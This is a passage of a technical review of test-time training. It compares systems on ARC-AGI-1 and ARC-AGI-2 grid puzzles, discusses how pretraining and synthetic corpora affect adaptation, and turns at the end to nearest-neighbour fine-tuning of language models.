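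There are too many possible programs to try them all, so a neural network predicts which instructions to try. With execution guidance, the system runs each instruction immediately and feeds the result to the network before it predicts the next one. Suppose the rule is "mirror the grid left to right, then shift everything one column to the right". After the first step, the grid differs from the target only by a shift. The network may have learned to predict that shift in training, even if its training data never combined the two operations in this order.

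Ouellette's system, GridCoder2, always extends the most probable program so far, considering every next instruction to which the network assigns a probability above 1 per cent. It stops when a program's output matches the target or after three minutes. The network's weights stay fixed during the search.

### Fourteen rules for training and seven for testing

Six of the training rules are single operations: mirroring the grid in either direction, shifting it by one cell to the right, up or down, and colouring all the filled cells green. The other eight each combine two of these. Six of the test rules combine the same operations in new ways, and the seventh is a shift to the left. Each test rule has ten puzzles.

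For test-time training, Ouellette used Omni-ARC, the second-place entry in the 2024 ARC contest, with its half-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2. Ouellette trained the model from random weights on the 14 rules, then trained a LoRA adapter on the three solved pairs of each test puzzle. Ouellette removed the transformed copies that could have turned a training rule into a test rule.

The other systems were an older GridCoder that doesn't run its programs step by step, GridCoder2's network without the search, and an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in which a pretrained language model writes and revises Python programs. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

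| Test rule | GridCoder2 | Older GridCoder | Network without search | AlphaEvolve | TTT from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shift right, colour green | 100 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Mirror left to right, shift right | 80 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3. Shift diagonally up and right | 100 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 4. Rotate by 180 degrees | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Mirror left to right, shift right, mirror top to bottom | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
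| 6. Colour green, shift diagonally | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 7. Shift left | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| All seven | 80 | 43 | 10 | 14 | 10 |

The results hardly changed over five runs. GridCoder2 and the network without search have the same weights, so the search accounts for the whole difference between 80 and 10 per cent.

Ouellette argues that the comparison favours TTT, if anything, because both systems had three minutes per puzzle and the TTT model trained on 800,000 pairs of grids, while GridCoder2 trained on 200,000. But GridCoder2 also learned from the correct program for every training pair, written in a language designed for such operations. The TTT model had to learn to produce the output grids without that help.

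Three minutes is also a short time to adapt a model trained on only 14 rules. It was enough for about 60 steps, or fewer than 2,000 training examples at the largest batch size Ouellette tried. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained a small VARC network from random weights, and it needed about 300,000 examples for a typical puzzle to reach its best scores.

GridCoder2 is limited in a different way, because it can't solve a puzzle whose rule its language can't express. Ouellette added 11 elements to the language and tested the system on real puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the original collection. It solved 15 of the 18 training puzzles that the language could express, but these 15 were only 1.5 per cent of the whole training set.

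A program that fits the examples can also be wrong in general. In one puzzle, GridCoder2 shifted the grid to the right without blanking the leftmost column, which worked because that column was already blank. Ouellette counts this as an innovative shortcut, but the program would fail on a grid with something in that column.

### Shifting left

Several training rules shift the grid to the right, but none shift it to the left. In a Task 7 puzzle, the filled cells move one column to the left in all three solved pairs. The TTT model trained on these pairs, which demonstrated the new rule, but still solved none of the ten puzzles.

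When Ouellette put the transformed copies back, the same kind of model solved nine of the ten. Mirroring reverses the direction of a shift, so some copies showed a shift to the left. The model had therefore practised the test rule during training, and Task 7 was no longer out-of-distribution.

The copies also contained the rule for Task 2, though less obviously. One training rule shifts the grid up and then mirrors it top to bottom, which is the same as mirroring it and then shifting it down. Rotating both grids by 270 degrees turns this rule into "mirror left to right, then shift right", which is Task 2. The score on this task rose from 10 to 70 per cent.

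GridCoder2 solved half of the Task 7 puzzles without such copies, probably because its instructions are small enough to recombine. A program can shift a grid by writing each colour at new coordinates. Shifting right adds one to the column number and shifting up subtracts one from the row number, so a program can shift left by combining familiar parts to subtract one from the column number. The system could also mirror the grid, shift it right and mirror it back. The older GridCoder, which has larger and more specialised instructions, solved none of the puzzles.

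AlphaEvolve solved all ten Task 7 puzzles but none from the other tasks. On Task 1, it found the colour change immediately but never found the shift. Its language model had been pretrained on a broad corpus, which probably included shifts to the left.

### Did pretraining already cover the test rules?

To find out why TTT does so well in ARC contests, Ouellette gave Qwen2 its pretrained weights back, along with the transformed copies, and tested it with and without the update. The table separates the two tasks that Ouellette traces to the copies from the other five:

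| Puzzles solved (%) | Tasks 2 and 7 | Other five tasks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no copies, with TTT | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| From scratch, with copies and TTT | 80 | 18 | 36 |
| Pretrained, with copies, no TTT | 95 | 32 | 50 |
| Pretrained, with copies and TTT | 100 | 86 | 90 |

Ouellette concludes that TTT mainly brings out knowledge that the model already has but doesn't use when it answers without TTT, and finds no substantial evidence that the model can learn new kinds of task at test time. On this view, fine-tuning helps with new tasks that fall within what pretraining covered but is not enough for others.

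The pretrained weights clearly matter, since they raised the score with TTT from 36 to 90 per cent. It is less clear that the update only recovered what the model had learned in pretraining. On the five tasks that the copies don't explain, the update raised the pretrained model's score by 54 points. Qwen2's corpus may have included code that transforms a matrix in the same ways, which Ouellette calls conceivable. But the model might instead have learned the separate operations in pretraining and learned how to combine them from the three pairs. Both explanations predict the same scores, and the pretraining data are unknown.

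Without those data, we can judge whether pretraining covered a task only after the test. If we base that judgement on whether the model succeeded, no result could count against the claim.

The models trained from scratch avoid this problem, but Ouellette doesn't report how they did before the test-time update, so we can't calculate what the update added. They also learned from a large corpus with only 14 rules, so a model could do well in training by recognising which rule it faced, without learning to infer a rule from examples. The models may therefore have failed on new rules because they were a poor starting point for adaptation. All seven test rules involve shifting, mirroring or recolouring, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of novelty.

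Ouellette cites *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) for the idea that pretraining sets the limit. Teterwak and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers on some kinds of picture and tested them on others, without adapting them at test time. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's representation of each test image matched its representation of the correct label. After fine-tuning, accuracy was almost zero on images with a poor match and almost perfect on those with a good match.

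Teterwak and colleagues show that coverage can be measured before fine-tuning, but their measure uses the correct label, which nobody has for a new input. They also measured how similar each test image was to its nearest neighbour in a pretraining corpus. This similarity predicted accuracy much less well, so even knowing what is in the corpus wouldn't tell us what the model had learned from it.

### Adaptation on new combinations

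*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that TTT can help with new combinations. Each puzzle has three rules, one triggered by an object's shape, one by its colour and one by a neighbouring object. For example, L-shaped objects might move down, and green objects might flip. Twelve solved examples show the rules separately and in pairs, and the new input requires all three at once.

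Two language models that another team had tuned on ARC-style puzzles solved fewer than 1 per cent of the three-rule puzzles when given the examples in the prompt. After training on the examples, they solved 73.7 and 78.2 per cent. The models' earlier training had probably included the individual movements, so the result is compatible with Ouellette's view that TTT needs familiar material. But the examples never showed the full combination, and the adapted models usually got it right. When they failed, they most often applied only two of the three rules.

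A much smaller network, with 5.7 million parameters, did as well without any update at test time, solving 78.3 per cent. Mondorf and colleagues had trained it on more than 80,000 puzzles of the same kind, varying the rules each time and leaving out the tested combinations. Training on a suitable task family can therefore replace the test-time update, at least within that family.

In *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024) compared TTT with another kind of search. Their model represents each rule as a list of numbers, and gradient steps at test time change this list but not the weights. In a simple task of pasting a pattern into a grid, this search reached 88 per cent on out-of-distribution patterns, while TTT never exceeded 1.8 per cent.

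On ARC's evaluation puzzles, however, the two methods scored about the same when given enough computing time. TTT's score rose from 5.9 per cent at the smallest budget to 16.0 per cent. Macfarlane and Bonnet had trained the network only on generated versions of ARC's training puzzles, so the rise is hard to attribute to hidden internet pretraining. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* also reports a benefit with known pretraining data. When the type of function changed, a small GPT-2 model made smaller errors with TTT than with in-context learning.

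Test-time training can work without pretraining. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, start a network of 76,000 parameters from random weights for each puzzle and train it for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. The method solves 20 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles.

The network's loss measures how much information it takes to describe the puzzle. The network generates all the grids from a random input, and the loss is the information needed to specify that input plus the information needed to correct mistakes in the known grids. A rule that explains several grids at once takes less information to describe than the grids themselves, so minimizing the loss favors such rules.

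A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's solved pairs scored 0.75 per cent. Liao and Gu built much of the missing knowledge into their network, which has an operation for shifting a grid by one cell and treats mirrored, rotated and recoloured puzzles alike. They also used ARC's training puzzles to improve the design, although the network never trained on them. Their result is a clear counterexample to the claim that TTT can only recover what pretraining covered, but the method is still tuned to grid puzzles.

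### Drawing more candidates

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested whether a model can overcome an unfamiliar task by trying more answers, as GridCoder2's success might suggest. They generated a much larger set of programs, about seven million arithmetic formulas with up to six operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine. A transformer receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that reproduces them.

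One study measured how similar formulas are in structure and, separately, how similar their graphs are. For each measure, the researchers trained a model on formulas from the central 80 per cent and tested it on new ones from the same region and from the remaining 20 per cent. Accuracy was 13.1 per cent for both familiar and unfamiliar graphs, but fell from 18.8 per cent for familiar structures to 13.0 per cent for unfamiliar ones.

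With ten attempts per problem, the model found a correct formula for 41.6 per cent of the problems with familiar structures and 30.5 per cent of those with unfamiliar ones. More attempts raised both scores, but the gap between them grew from 5.8 to 11.1 percentage points. As a share of the score on familiar structures, the gap shrank only from 30 to 27 per cent. Larger models didn't close the gap either.

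Drawing more answers is not a weight update. If each independent attempt has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of success, ten independent attempts have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If p is zero, that chance stays at zero with any number of attempts. TTT changes the weights and can therefore change p. Voigt and colleagues did not test TTT, so we can't tell from their results whether training on the 1,000 pairs would have narrowed the gap. Unlike GridCoder2, their model also did not run partial formulas and use the results to choose its next step.

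Formulas with unusual structures could be harder to find regardless of training, so distribution shift may not explain the whole gap. A model trained on those structures would have been a better baseline.

In another experiment, they varied the selection of training formulas. One set spread them evenly over different structures and another over different graphs. A third, which they call diverse, sampled evenly from distinct functions and included different formulas for the same function. These are the percentages solved in one attempt:

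| Training set | Diverse test | Graph-based test | Structure-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Spread over graphs | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Spread over structures | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

All three training sets contained a million formulas, so the differences in results come from the choice of formulas. Diverse training gave the most stable results, although the model trained on a spread of graphs did far better on its own kind of test. Voigt and colleagues attribute the stability to distance, since almost every formula in the diverse test set had a close neighbour in the diverse training set. When they tested models on a different selection from the one used in training, the formulas the models solved were closer to the training data, on average, than those they missed.

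This experiment changed how often different formulas appeared but didn't exclude any group of structures from training. Diverse training still worked when familiar kinds of formula became more or less common. Voigt and colleagues did not test whether it would also help with structures missing from training.

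## From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2: what a larger corpus buys

In 2025 the organisers of the ARC contest replaced its puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle still used coloured grids, gave a few solved examples and allowed two attempts. The winning team trained its model on more than 100,000 puzzles, most of them synthetic. Comparing results on the two sets gives a rough test of how far a larger corpus helps a model adapt to harder tasks.

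### Harder puzzles in the same format

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains why the organisers wanted new puzzles. Four contests had used the same 100 private puzzles and had given entrants about 10,000 scores on them, and each score revealed a little about the answers. Many of the puzzles could also be solved by brute force. Together, the entries to the 2020 contest had solved 49 per cent of the private set, all by some form of program search.

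The designers of ARC-AGI-2 wanted puzzles where several rules interact, each step depends on the result of the last, a cue in the grid decides which rule applies, or symbols get their meaning inside the puzzle. For example, a legend in one corner might show that shapes with one hole turn red and shapes with two turn blue, and the next puzzle would have a different legend or none. The grids are larger too. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports a median input of 361 cells for the public evaluation puzzles, compared with 100 for the training puzzles.

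ARC-AGI-2 has 120 public evaluation puzzles, 120 semi-private ones and 120 private ones. The organisers keep the last two sets hidden, but they send the semi-private puzzles to commercial models over the internet, so these could leak. *ARC Prize 2025* lists 400 training puzzles, while the teams that trained on the public files count 1,000. Nguyen and Trinh found 767 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles among those 1,000 and another six among the public evaluation puzzles.

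Several systems that train on a puzzle's own examples have scores on both collections:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | Test set | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects | 53.5 | Private | 16.5 | Private |
| MindsAI | 55.5 | Private | 12.6 | Private |
| VARC | 54.5 | Public evaluation | 8.3 | Not named |
| TRM | 44.6 | Public evaluation | 7.8 | Public evaluation |
| CompressARC | 20 | Public evaluation | 4 | Not named |

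CompressARC, Liao and Gu's network, trains on one puzzle at a time from random weights. The ARChitects and MindsAI are contest teams, and both changed their systems between the two years. The ARChitects, for instance, replaced a language model that writes the grid cell by cell with one that fills in hidden cells in any order. The drops in the two teams' scores therefore understate how much harder the new puzzles were. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that the previous year's contest systems scored in the low single digits when ARC-AGI-2 came out.

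Program search also scored lower on ARC-AGI-2. Guillermo Barbadillo, whose Omni-ARC had scored 40 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 set, spent most of 2025 on a system that searches for programs and trains itself on what it finds. In *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, Barbadillo (2025) reports that the system did better than search alone for the same number of attempts, but had not solved any of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

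Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and found that scores fall by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whatever the method. They take this as a sign that all current methods are bad at combining rules. But the factor varies more than they suggest. It ranges from 3.2 to 6.6 in the table, and in their own survey Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think falls only from over 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 to 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

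A lower score on harder puzzles isn't by itself a failure of adaptation. CompressARC has no training data, yet its score still fell from 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 to 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the newer puzzles aren't difficult only because they lie outside the teams' training data. Liao and Gu used ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles when they designed the network, so its built-in operations may suit the older collection better. Even so, much of the fall in the table probably comes from difficulty that would have hurt any small model.

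### How NVARC prepares for a puzzle

NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won in 2025. Sorokin and Puget's *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025* lists three components: a pipeline that generates puzzles in several stages, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 system, and an improved version of TRM.

A language model wrote both the puzzles and the code that produces their grids. Nguyen and Trinh, who compared several puzzle generators, found only one check in NVARC's description, which is that the code runs. This check removes broken programs but doesn't detect programs that compute the same rule, so the corpus could contain far fewer distinct rules than puzzles. It also doesn't test whether a puzzle's examples are enough to determine its rule.

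The training mix also included RE-ARC, which generates new examples for the 400 training rules of ARC-AGI-1, and two smaller public collections. About 90 per cent of the mix was synthetic. The full mix contained 104,539 puzzles, and NVARC made altered copies of them to produce 3.26 million training samples, about 31 per puzzle. Figures in the millions in accounts of NVARC therefore refer to the number of copies, not the number of rules.

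NVARC fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen3 language model with four billion parameters on these samples. The model's vocabulary has only 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a marker for a new row, so it can no longer write anything except grids. When a new puzzle arrives, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It adds a fresh LoRA adapter of rank 256 and trains it once on each of 128 altered copies of the solved examples. These combine the eight rotations and reflections of a grid with 16 recolourings.
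2. It presents the new input in 16 altered versions and searches each for likely output grids, one cell at a time. It abandons a partial grid as soon as the model gives it a probability below 0.2.
3. It converts the surviving grids back to the original orientation and colours, and measures how probable the model finds each of them in eight new versions.
4. It ranks the grids by how often the search found them, minus a penalty for low probability, and submits the top two.

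The threshold of 0.2 is strict because the probability of a grid is the product of the probabilities of its cells. For a grid of 361 cells to reach the threshold, the model has to give each cell a probability of about 99.6 per cent on average. Without training on the puzzle, a model will rarely assign probabilities that high when the rule is new to it.

Three scores have been reported for NVARC. The official one, 24.0 per cent, comes from the private set, although NVIDIA announced it as a public leaderboard score. Nguyen and Trinh also cite 27.6 per cent for NVARC's grid model in 2025 and 29.7 per cent for the version the team later released, both on hidden puzzles. These are most likely semi-private scores, since Nguyen and Trinh ran the released model four times on the semi-private set and got between 28.5 and 29.9 per cent.

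The three numbers don't establish that the model improved. With 120 puzzles and a true success rate of 25%, random variation in which puzzles were chosen is enough to give a standard error of about 4 points. Scores also vary between repeated runs of identical set-ups on the semi-private set, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

It is harder to say how much of the score comes from the test-time update. Nguyen and Trinh sampled answers from the released model with its weights frozen and had a larger language model choose two. This scored 10.4 per cent on the semi-private set, compared with an average of 29.0 per cent for the full method. But they had removed the search as well as the update, so the 18.5-point difference is the combined effect of both. On ARC-AGI-1, Chollet and colleagues knew of no language model that scored above 11 per cent by predicting grids directly without test-time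 training. The ARChitects used test-time training and scored 53.5 per cent on the private set. The update still seems to help on ARC-AGI-2, though by fewer points.

The adaptation settings also mattered. A learning rate five times smaller gave 25.7 per cent on the semi-private set in a single run. Training longer, with a slightly looser search threshold, gave 20.0 per cent. Before each run, Nguyen and Trinh tested the new settings on four puzzles. Over 49 runs, the results of this quick test had a correlation of only 0.14 with the semi-private scores.

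Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, report that a ten-step update reduced their 20-million-parameter model's score on the public evaluation set from 21.7 per cent to zero. After the update, the model no longer produced a single valid grid. An update can certainly break a small model's output format, but the starting score is doubtful. In every test of this model, the reported accuracy is identical to the share of outputs that were valid grids, as if any valid grid had counted as correct.

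### What earlier training saves at test time

NVARC's results don't separate the effect of its corpus from that of its language model, which had been trained on a vast amount of text. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck's study of VARC and TRM avoids this problem because neither network had been trained on internet data. Its full results break down the scores by how much the networks trained on the 400 training puzzles and on each test puzzle's own examples.

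They measured training in presentations, the number of times the network trains on an example pair:

presentations = number of original pairs × altered versions of each × repetitions of each version

The table gives the percentage of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles that each network solved. At test time, VARC used 51 versions of each puzzle and TRM used 1,001, as in their original designs. A test puzzle with three pairs received about 15,300 presentations in the short form of test-time training and 300,300 in the long form.

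| Earlier training on other puzzles | VARC, short | VARC, long | TRM, short | TRM, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 34.4 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| 40 million presentations, 51 versions | 34.9 | 39.4 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| 130 million presentations, 51 versions | 34.3 | 40.0 | 31.4 | 37.5 |
| 40 million presentations, 1,001 versions | 28.8 | 35.8 | 28.8 | 34.6 |
| 130 million presentations, 1,001 versions | 29.8 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 35.8 |

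Without earlier training, TRM solved almost nothing with short test-time training. After training on other puzzles, whose rules differ from those in the test, it solved around 30 per cent with the same amount of test-time training. VARC relied less on earlier training. With no corpus but twenty times as much training per test puzzle, it scored 34.4 per cent, about the same as the 34.9 per cent it scored with a corpus and short test-time training.

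For VARC, the corpus mainly saved time. Forty million presentations took 86.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the short form then took about 12 hours for all 400 test puzzles. The long form without a corpus took 191 hours. A developer with many puzzles to solve would prefer the corpus, since the 86.5 hours are needed only once.

Training more on the same puzzles had mixed effects. Increasing puzzle presentations from 40 to 130 million helped TRM in all eight comparisons but VARC in only four. Raising the number of altered versions from 51 to 1,001 in the earlier training lowered VARC's score in all eight. Rotating or recolouring a grid adds training data, but the network learns little from the extra copies that it couldn't have learned from fewer.

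New examples of the old rules seem to help far more. VARC's developers originally trained it on 400,000 pairs generated by RE-ARC, and it scored 54.5 per cent. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left out RE-ARC and had only 1,302 original pairs. With the same number of presentations and the same short form at test time, VARC scored 34.9 per cent. The gap of almost 20 points is large, though other differences between the two studies could contribute to it. Neither corpus contained more than 400 rules. Training on a thousand different grids for each rule may make a network better at identifying which features of an example matter, which would help it with rules it has not seen.

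### Learning from the test puzzles alone

At the other extreme, CompressARC uses no corpus. Liao and Gu followed its training on a puzzle where lines divide the grid into boxes and the colour of each box depends on its position. After 50 steps, the network was drawing the dividing lines. After 200, it produced patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350 it had the right colour for each direction from the centre. They found that the trained network had stored the positions of the lines and a table linking colours to directions. In some repeat runs, the network lost part of this information early and typically didn't recover the answer.

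The network's design lets it extend a pattern a short distance but not a long one, so on a puzzle that needs a long extension it draws the first part correctly and guesses the rest. To make it do more, a developer has to build in another operation, whereas a network trained on a corpus might learn that operation from examples.

Liao and Gu also quote two scores for HRM, the network from which TRM descends. HRM solved 31 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles when it trained only on the solved examples from all the test puzzles together, and 40.3 per cent when it also trained on the training puzzles. It therefore achieved most of its score without the training puzzles, which added 9 points.

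### Moving a trained network to harder puzzles

McGovern tested transfer between the two collections directly. He took a copy of TRM that another researcher had trained on ARC-AGI-1 and trained it further on the solved examples from all 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 together. He then used it to predict the missing outputs.

TRM gives every puzzle, and every altered copy of a puzzle, its own list of 512 numbers, which the network takes as input along with the grid. The list describes the puzzle's rule, so one way to adapt to a new puzzle is to learn only its list and leave the weights alone, as Macfarlane and Bonnet did. When McGovern tried this, the score was close to zero, though it should have been enough if the network already contained every operation it needed. Adding a LoRA adapter didn't help much. The score rose substantially only when he updated all seven million of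 the network's weights, either from the start or after first training the lists for a while.

Starting from the ARC-AGI-1 network, the full update made progress in a small fraction of the steps that training from random weights requires. McGovern concludes that training on easier puzzles can help a network adapt faster to harder ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because six of the 120 test puzzles (5 per cent) also appear in ARC-AGI-1, and TRM usually scores only 8 to 10 per cent on the test set. The overlap affects the comparison of updates less, since the networks in which only the lists were trained had seen the same six puzzles and still solved almost nothing.

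For the contest, McGovern trained three networks on different collections and adapted each to the hidden puzzles within the twelve-hour limit:

| Puzzles in the earlier training | Number | Semi-private ARC-AGI-2 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 training and public evaluation puzzles, plus ConceptARC | 1,280 | 6.7 |
| Nearly the same collection plus 50 new puzzles, trained for twice as long | 1,320 | 4.3 |
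| Only puzzles near the difficulty of the test | 230 | 1.3 |

The third collection was the closest to the test. Almost half of it came from the public evaluation set, and McGovern had filtered the rest by removing puzzles that a small commercial model could solve with a Python program. It gave the worst result despite the longest training. He suspects that the easier puzzles add a useful variety of concepts. He is also right to warn about noise, since submissions of the first network with small changes in procedure scored between 3.3 and 6.7 per cent, and a single puzzle is worth 0.8 points. The gap between the scores for the first and second collections is within that noise, but the score for the third is below the whole range.

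### More puzzles or more realistic ones

Nguyen and Trinh built a corpus that corrects the weaknesses they saw in NVARC's. It has 95,993 puzzles and 12,000 rules, each written as a short program in a formal language. They kept a program only if it behaved differently from all the others on a fixed set of test grids. For each puzzle, they checked that the examples rule out up to eight of the rules most similar to the correct one, as well as every rule that differs from it in a single element. They also rejected puzzles that any of 12 simple shortcuts could solve, such as cropping the grid or swapping two colours.

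They then continued training NVARC's released model on different mixtures of puzzles before the usual update on each puzzle. The real puzzles were all the public ones from both ARC collections, 1,147 after removing duplicates.

| Further training of NVARC's model | Runs | Average semi-private ARC-AGI-2 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 29.0 |
| Real puzzles | 22 | 31.7 |
| Real puzzles, with better use of the hardware at test time | 5 | 33.1 |
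| Real puzzles and all 95,993 synthetic ones | 1 | 28.6 |
| Real puzzles and 5,580 synthetic ones | 1 | 28.1 |
| 86 per cent synthetic puzzles from an older generator | 1 | 28.5 |
| 36,000 synthetic puzzles covering every grid size, with some real ones | 2 | 26.9 |

About a thousand real puzzles raised the score by nearly 3 points. No model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic puzzles came near the average of the model trained on real puzzles alone, and this gap is hard to attribute to chance. The ranking among the mixtures means little, because each had only one or two runs and they differed in training length and other settings.

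The last row, however, shows a model that became much better at one family of puzzles but no better at the family it was meant for. Training on the 36,000 puzzles raised its accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator from 5.8 to 61.7 per cent. On 47 test inputs from real evaluation puzzles, the number it solved went from nine to eight.

The reason may be that the synthetic puzzles are narrow. In the 95,993-puzzle corpus, every input has six colours and a key in the border that gives each colour its role. The output is never larger than the input, and it is smaller in 83.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the public evaluation set. Each puzzle applies a single rule with steps in a fixed order, whereas ARC-AGI-2 was designed to include rules that interact or depend on a cue. So even with twelve thousand distinct rules, the corpus may cover only a small part of what the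 test requires.

A synthetic corpus may teach a model to adapt, or it may bring the test puzzles inside the training distribution. *ARC Prize 2025* leans towards the second explanation and argues that the performance of current AI systems depends on how well their training covers a subject. Vahdati and colleagues interpret NVARC's need for so many synthetic examples in the same way. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments fit this view, since extra puzzles helped only when they came from the real collections. The real puzzles they used included the 120 public evaluation puzzles, which McGovern considers very close in distribution to the hidden sets.

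But coverage does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, a model with a suitable corpus should solve the puzzles without an update, and NVARC's frozen model solved only about a tenth of the semi-private set. TRM is a clearer case, because training on 400 other puzzles raised its score from 2 to about 30 per cent after a short update, although the test rules were new. Nguyen and Trinh also gave NVARC's released model 30 puzzles from their own corpus, in a format it had never trained on. It solved two before the update and six after, so the ability to adapt carried over somewhat to an unfamiliar kind of grid puzzle.

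As with Ouellette's pretrained model, both answers could be partly right, with the corpus supplying common parts and the update combining them for one puzzle. That would explain why variety helped more than either the number of puzzles or their closeness in difficulty, and why more puzzles built from a limited set of parts added nothing to a model already trained on 100,000. Researchers could test this by withholding certain operations, as Ouellette did, from one of two equally large training corpora. NVARC's results can't settle the question, because only the organisers can compare the hidden puzzles with its corpus.

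### Where ARC-AGI-2 stands now

In 2024, Chollet and colleagues expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their training. The leading systems on ARC-AGI-2 are instead large reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering and ordinarily keep their weights fixed. Vahdati and colleagues recorded 84.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think on the public leaderboard in February 2026. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series* reported a verified score of 92.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so neither score is directly comparable with NVARC's 24.0 per cent on the private set.

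The main argument for the smaller systems used to be their low cost. NVARC's contest entry spent about $0.20 per puzzle, and Gemini 3 Deep Think spent $13.62. Nguyen and Trinh weaken this argument because they also ran reasoning models on the contest's hardware, four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 44.0 per cent on the semi-private set, and a larger one that uses only part of its network for each word scored 56.7 per cent. Their best version of NVARC averaged 33.1 per cent. Both reasoning models wrote and checked programs as well as reasoning in text, and neither updated its weights for each puzzle. The researchers made 189 runs on the same 120 hidden puzzles while developing these systems, so their best scores are probably somewhat too high, but not by 20 points.

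A model can therefore do very well on ARC-AGI-2 without test-time training. ARC-AGI-2 is no longer a good test of whether a test-time update would improve the strongest models further, because a model that scores 92.5 per cent on 120 puzzles fails only about nine.

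## Training on nearest neighbours: what a larger model changes

The puzzle results provide little evidence about how model size affects test-time training, because the strongest models usually don't adapt. With ordinary text and photographs, researchers can apply the same update to models of many sizes.

*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (Hardt and Sun, 2023) describes a method that searches a large collection of text for passages resembling the test input, trains the model on them, and resets the weights before the next input. The method needs neither an invented task, such as predicting rotation, nor solved examples from the user. It is a modern form of the local learning that Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik tried on handwritten digits in 1992, when they retrained only the last layer of their network.

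### One step for each neighbour

Hardt and Sun searched the Pile, a public corpus of 210 million passages from 22 sources, including web pages, scientific papers, emails and program code. A separate network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar passages get similar lists. For each test passage, the program finds the 50 closest embeddings, which takes a little over a second with the index split across 180 servers.

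The method then takes one gradient step on each neighbour, starting with the closest. It uses the language model's original training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text. The opposite order did much worse, perhaps because the first step is the largest and the closest passage gives it the best direction. Hardt and Sun kept each model's default learning rate and tuned nothing else.

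They measured the result in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte of text, where lower is better. A model that predicts a text well needs few bits to specify what comes next. These are some of the results for a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters:

| Bits per byte | Unadapted | Neighbours in the prompt | Trained on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code (GitHub) | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.51 |
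| European Parliament proceedings | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.15 |
| Company emails (Enron) | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Web pages | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Unpublished books (BookCorpus2) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Whole test | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.85 |

GPT-2 was trained on web pages but not on most of the other sources, and the gains were largest on the kinds of text missing from its training data. Training on the neighbours also worked better than putting them in the prompt, although GPT-2 had not been trained to use retrieved text and its prompt had room for only some of it.

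The update made this model worse on only one of the 22 sources, BookCorpus2. One possible reason is that the embedding network reads only the beginning of a long text, so the program picks a book by its opening pages and then trains on all of it, with one step per chunk.

The program searches with the whole test passage, including the words the model has to predict, so there is a risk of leakage. Hardt and Sun checked this on a small GPT-2 by searching with the first half of each passage and testing on the second. The update lowered the overall score to 83 per cent of its original value, compared with 82 per cent when searching with the whole passage, so leakage explains little of the gain. About 4 per cent of the validation passages had a nearly exact copy in the collection.

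### When the neighbours repeat each other

The closest passages may all contain the same information. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. The two nearest neighbours both give his age, but neither mentions children.

Their selection method, SIFT, chooses passages that together leave the least uncertainty about the answer. Let c be the list of similarities between the test input and the chosen passages, and K the table of similarities among the passages themselves. With embeddings of length 1, the remaining uncertainty is

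σ² = 1 − cᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹c

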